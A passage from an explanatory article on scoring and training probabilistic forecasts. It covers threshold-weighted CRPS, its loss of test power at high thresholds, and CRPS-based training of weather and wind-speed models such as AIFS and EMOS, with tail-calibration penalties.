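In practice both forecasts are usually wrong, so a second simulation compared two wrong forecasts in a setting that should have suited tail weighting. It used samples of 100 and three distributions that differed only above zero. One was normal, one had a heavy upper tail from a Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and the third was an equal mixture of the two. Each test compared the mixture with one of the pure distributions, using outcomes drawn from the other. Because half of the mixture is the true distribution, it should score better in both tests.

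When the outcomes were normal, weighting seemed to work. The twCRPS favored the mixture over the heavy-tailed forecast more often as the threshold rose. But when the outcomes were heavy-tailed, the test almost never correctly favored the mixture over the normal forecast at high thresholds. Instead, it increasingly favored the normal forecast, which had the worse tail.

This happens because many samples contain no outcome above a high threshold. With the heavy-tailed distribution and a threshold of 4, about 44% of samples of 100 have none. In those samples, each forecast's twCRPS is the same every day and depends only on how much probability it puts beyond the threshold, so the forecast with the lighter tail always scores better. The daily score difference is also constant, so its estimated standard error is zero and even a tiny difference looks decisive. The apparent success with normal outcomes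 may have the same cause, since the mixture had the lighter tail in that comparison.

Weighting the CRPS toward the tail can reduce a test's power even in huge samples. Taillardat and colleagues compared a perfect forecaster with one who always issued the long-run distribution, using 100,000 cases. The perfect forecaster led by 44.7 standard errors when the weighting started at the 87.5% quantile, but by only 21.7 when it started at the 97.5% quantile. Matching the first result at the higher threshold would therefore take about four times as many cases. Raising the threshold also reversed the ranking of two imperfect forecasters. A forecaster who exaggerated every forecast beat the long-run forecaster by 9.9 standard errors at the lower threshold but lost by 2.6 at the higher one.

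In the data on US growth and inflation, scoring only the extreme quarters moved the model with changing volatility out of first place. The twCRPS mostly ranked it first again, but the p-values for differences between models were generally larger than with the ordinary CRPS. The twCRPS is more relevant to performance in the tail, but with only about ten extreme quarters, there was less evidence to distinguish the models.

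## Training a model on the CRPS or on a tail-weighted score

A score affects a model's forecasts when it is used to train the model, not just to compare finished models, because training adjusts the model's parameters to make its average score on past data as low as possible.

With enough data, training on any strictly proper score leads to the true distribution if the model can produce it. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that real models usually can't. The choice of score then determines which errors remain.

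For example, take the index with jumps on 1% of days, and suppose the model can only issue a normal distribution centred on zero. Its one parameter is the standard deviation, which different scores set very differently:

| Score used for training | Standard deviation | Average CRPS | Forecast frequency of a move beyond 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.02 | 0.633 | 1 day in 1.1 million |
| Logarithmic score | 1.41 | 0.651 | 1 day in 2,500 |
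| twCRPS beyond ±5 | 1.99 | 0.717 | 1 day in 84 |
| (True distribution) | – | 0.633 | 1 day in 162 |

All three scores are proper, but none of the fitted forecasts is right. Training on the CRPS fits the calm days and barely accounts for the jumps. Training on the twCRPS makes large moves just beyond 5 about twice as frequent as they should be, which compensates for a normal tail that falls too fast further out. It also makes the spread on calm days twice as large as it should be.

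### Why weather models train on the CRPS

The first AI weather models minimised the squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm could be in either of two places, the average is a blurred storm covering both. Ensembles built from such models tend to have too little spread, according to *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), which describes ECMWF's alternative.

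The model starts several forecasts from the same weather and feeds different random noise into each. Training adjusts the network to lower the CRPS of this small ensemble against the actual weather. The CRPS suits this method because, unlike the logarithmic score, it can be computed from simulated values alone. Two forecasts are enough for training because the fair CRPS corrects for ensemble size. The trained model can then produce an ensemble of any size.

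If all members but one equal the outcome, the fair CRPS is zero whatever value the last member takes, so training does nothing to correct that member. Lang and colleagues therefore use an "almost fair" CRPS, which is 95% fair and 5% uncorrected. With four members, three of them exactly right, the loss is then about 0.003 times the last member's distance from the outcome, which gives a small gradient that pulls that member toward the outcome.

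ECMWF (2025) put the resulting system, AIFS ENS, into daily operation on 1 July 2025, running 51 forecasts at a time. Version 2 followed on 12 May 2026 with what ECMWF's newsletter calls a new multi-scale loss function. Other developers use similar methods. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) lists FourCastNet 3, whose CRPS loss also has spatial and spectral weights. The approach is also fast because each member needs only one pass through the network, as *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) notes. Diffusion models, the main alternative, start from noise and refine it gradually.

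### Narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood

Minimising the logarithmic score is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model. Fitting by CRPS tends to give narrower distributions. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that an asymmetry we saw for normal forecasts is general. If a forecast has the right shape but the wrong scale, the CRPS and the energy score always penalise doubling the scale more than halving it. For a normal distribution, the logarithmic score does the opposite:

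| Error in the standard deviation | Excess CRPS | Excess logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 0.046 | 0.81 |
| Twice the true value | 0.092 | 0.32 |

This asymmetry matters when every available forecast is wrong. It doesn't bias a model that can produce the true distribution, since that distribution still gets the best expected score under both rules. In rankings of COVID-19 forecasters, Buchweitz and colleagues found that those with relatively wide forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic score as under the CRPS, while the reverse was true for those with narrow forecasts.

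Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, traced the difference in width between CRPS and likelihood fits to the tails of the assumed distribution. They corrected ECMWF temperature forecasts for 11 places in central Europe, using data from 2011 to 2016. At an Alpine site, normal distributions fitted by CRPS were narrower than those fitted by likelihood at every lead time. At some lead times, the 90% intervals from the CRPS fit contained too few outcomes, while those from the likelihood fit contained too many. With the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution, the two methods gave almost the same forecasts.

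They confirmed the explanation with simulated data from a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Minimizing the CRPS and maximizing the likelihood gave different spreads when they fitted a normal distribution but similar spreads when they fitted a logistic one, where maximum likelihood was slightly more precise. Fitting a model both ways is therefore an easy check on the assumed distribution. If the spreads differ clearly and there are plenty of data, the distribution probably has the wrong shape, and changing it is likely to help more than choosing between the two scores.

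### Training for high winds

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, changed the score while keeping the same distribution. They corrected the UK Met Office's 18-member ensemble forecasts of wind speed two days ahead at 124 stations, training on forecasts from April 2019 to December 2020 and testing on the following 15 months.

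The correction method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), turns each ensemble into a normal or logistic distribution, truncated to exclude negative wind speeds. The distribution's centre depends on the ensemble's mean, its width depends on the ensemble's spread, and both vary with the season. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues put stations with similar winds together, forming four groups, and fitted one model to each group.

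They first tried an improper loss that gives high observed winds more weight. On winds above the 90th percentile, the resulting model's CRPS was 26% better than that of the model trained on the ordinary CRPS, but its Brier score for exceeding that percentile was 18% worse over all cases. Training with this loss had made the model predict high winds too often, which is the same problem as the forecaster's dilemma.

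The twCRPS avoids this problem because it is proper. The thresholds were each station's 80th and 90th percentiles in the training data. Training on the twCRPS improved the twCRPS on the test data by an average of about 0.8% at the lower threshold and 1.3% at the higher one, and by about 1.4% and 2.5% in the best cases. The models were also better calibrated in the tail at thresholds above the one used in training.

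The ordinary CRPS got worse, by an average of 3.6% for the normal version and 2.9% for the logistic version at the higher threshold. Larger gains in the tail tended to come with larger losses elsewhere. Maximum likelihood did worse than CRPS training on both scores.

The gain also depends on having enough data. When Wessel, Ferro and colleagues trained models on random sets of stations, the twCRPS improved consistently only with the larger sets, and the higher threshold required more stations. Training on single stations brought little benefit. Even with all the data, the gain shrank near the 99th percentile.

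### Why the tail and the body compete

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues used simulations to show which parameters each score helps to estimate. They drew 1,000 values from a mixture of a normal distribution (40%) and a generalised Pareto distribution (60%). One parameter set the centre of the normal part and another set how heavy the Pareto tail was.

When only the tail parameter was unknown, training on either the CRPS or the twCRPS estimated it reliably. When both parameters were unknown, training on the CRPS estimated the centre well but couldn't identify the tail parameter. Training on the twCRPS above the 90th percentile estimated the tail parameter well but couldn't identify the centre, because the shape of the distribution outside the tail barely affects that score.

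In this simulation, the model had a separate parameter for the tail and could match the true distribution exactly, so with enough data both scores would lead to the same answer. The trade-off appears when the same parameters control both the tail and the rest of the distribution, as in EMOS. Widening a normal distribution to cover high winds also widens it for ordinary winds, as it did for the index with jumps.

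### Two ways to soften the trade-off

One remedy is to train on both scores at once, minimising

CRPS + γ × twCRPS,

where γ sets the emphasis on the tail. This is a twCRPS with weight 1 below the threshold and 1 + γ above it, so it is strictly proper. With γ = 20, the normal version kept nearly all of its gain in the tail, while the loss in average CRPS fell from 3.6% to 1.6%.

The other remedy is to train two models, one on each score, and average their cumulative functions:

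F = λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₂,

where F₁ comes from the CRPS-trained model and F₂ from the twCRPS-trained one. With λ = 0.6, this pool kept much of the gain in the tail and avoided most of the loss in CRPS.

The formula for the CRPS explains why pooling works so well. Because the score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome,

CRPS(F, y) = λ CRPS(F₁, y) + (1 − λ) CRPS(F₂, y) − λ(1 − λ) ∫ (F₁ − F₂)² dx.

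The last term improves the pool's score more when the models disagree more. The same formula holds for the twCRPS, with the integral restricted to the tail. With λ = 0.6, the pool therefore has at most 40% of the loss in CRPS and at least 40% of the gain in twCRPS.

Pooling also lets users change the balance without retraining. But it always adds spread, so the pooled forecast could be too wide if the two models' forecasts are already wide enough. Joint training is simpler to run, since it produces a single model.

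### Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration

A good twCRPS doesn't guarantee tail calibration, because a model can offset unreliable probabilities by distinguishing dangerous days well from others. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues therefore added a direct penalty for tail miscalibration to the CRPS, in a study first released in 2025 and published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2026.

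The penalty combines the occurrence ratio O with the z values from the tail calibration check. With k outcomes above the threshold and their z values sorted from lowest to highest, it is

TMCB = (1/k) Σ |O z₍ᵢ₎ − i/k|.

Suppose the forecasts implied that two outcomes would exceed the threshold, but four did, with z values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The forecasts of the sizes are as good as they can be, but the penalty is 0.625 because O is 2. If the forecasts had implied four, the penalty would be zero.

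A tail that is too light makes both O and the z values too high, so the two errors reinforce each other. They can partly cancel in the combined plot described earlier, which is why Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues chose this version. The penalty is not a proper score, but the true distribution has no tail miscalibration, so it remains the optimum after the penalty is added, provided the model can reach it.

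They used the same 124 stations, forecasts three days ahead, and a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile. They tested EMOS and two neural networks. The first network outputs the centre and width of a normal distribution without negative values, and the second turns random noise into a sample of 250 wind speeds. They trained each network 100 times from different random starts.

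The 100 versions of the first network had almost the same average CRPS and were all well calibrated overall. But purely because of randomness in training, some were reasonably well calibrated in the tail and others were severely miscalibrated there, and their CRPS couldn't be used to tell which were which. All 100 versions of the second, more flexible network were miscalibrated in the tail.

The table shows how adding either the tail penalty or the twCRPS to the loss, both with γ = 5, changed the results. Positive numbers are improvements over training on the CRPS alone.

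| Model | Added to the loss | CRPS | twCRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −1.2% | −187% | +65% |
| EMOS | twCRPS | −0.1% | +0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| First network | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −0.7% | −16% | +2% |
| First network | twCRPS | −0.1% | +0.3% | +10% | +49% |
| Second network | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −2.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Second network | twCRPS | −0.2% | +0.4% | +1% | +49% |

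The 187% deterioration looks worse than it is because EMOS was already well calibrated overall. The improvement in the tail was larger than this deterioration in absolute terms. The two additions have different scales, so the same γ doesn't give them the same emphasis.

Still, adding the twCRPS looks like the better default. It improved tail calibration by 45–49% in all three models and barely worsened the CRPS, while the tail penalty made the twCRPS worse every time. The penalty is awkward to compute because it depends on all the training cases together, while networks normally learn from small batches. Both additions made tail calibration vary less between training runs. They helped most when the original network was badly miscalibrated, and could slightly harm one that was already good.

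### Testing a model on something other than its training loss

A model's score on its own training objective is a poor guide to its overall quality, even on new data. In the test period, the model trained on the improper wind loss beat the CRPS-trained model by 9.5% on that loss but overpredicted high winds. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues saw the same problem when they penalised only errors in the predicted sizes of extreme winds. The networks improved on that measure by moving far too much probability above the threshold, and their CRPS and tail calibration got much worse.

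Developers should therefore keep at least one tail measure out of the training loss and use it only for evaluation. For a model trained partly on the twCRPS, this could be the occurrence ratio at several thresholds, including some above the training threshold. For a model trained with the tail penalty, the twCRPS is a natural choice. If developers use a measure to choose γ or to pick the best of 100 training runs, that measure becomes part of training, and they need another measure or a fresh test period.

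The same caution applies to the ordinary CRPS. Gebetsberger and colleagues found that models fitted by CRPS did better on the CRPS, and models fitted by likelihood did better on the logarithmic score. A benchmark that ranks models by CRPS therefore gives an advantage to models trained on the CRPS.

Body and tail scores also belong in the same table, because either one alone can mislead. The tail penalty improved the tail calibration of EMOS by 65% but worsened its CRPS by 4.8%. Some of the 100 networks were badly wrong about high winds, which their CRPS did not reveal.
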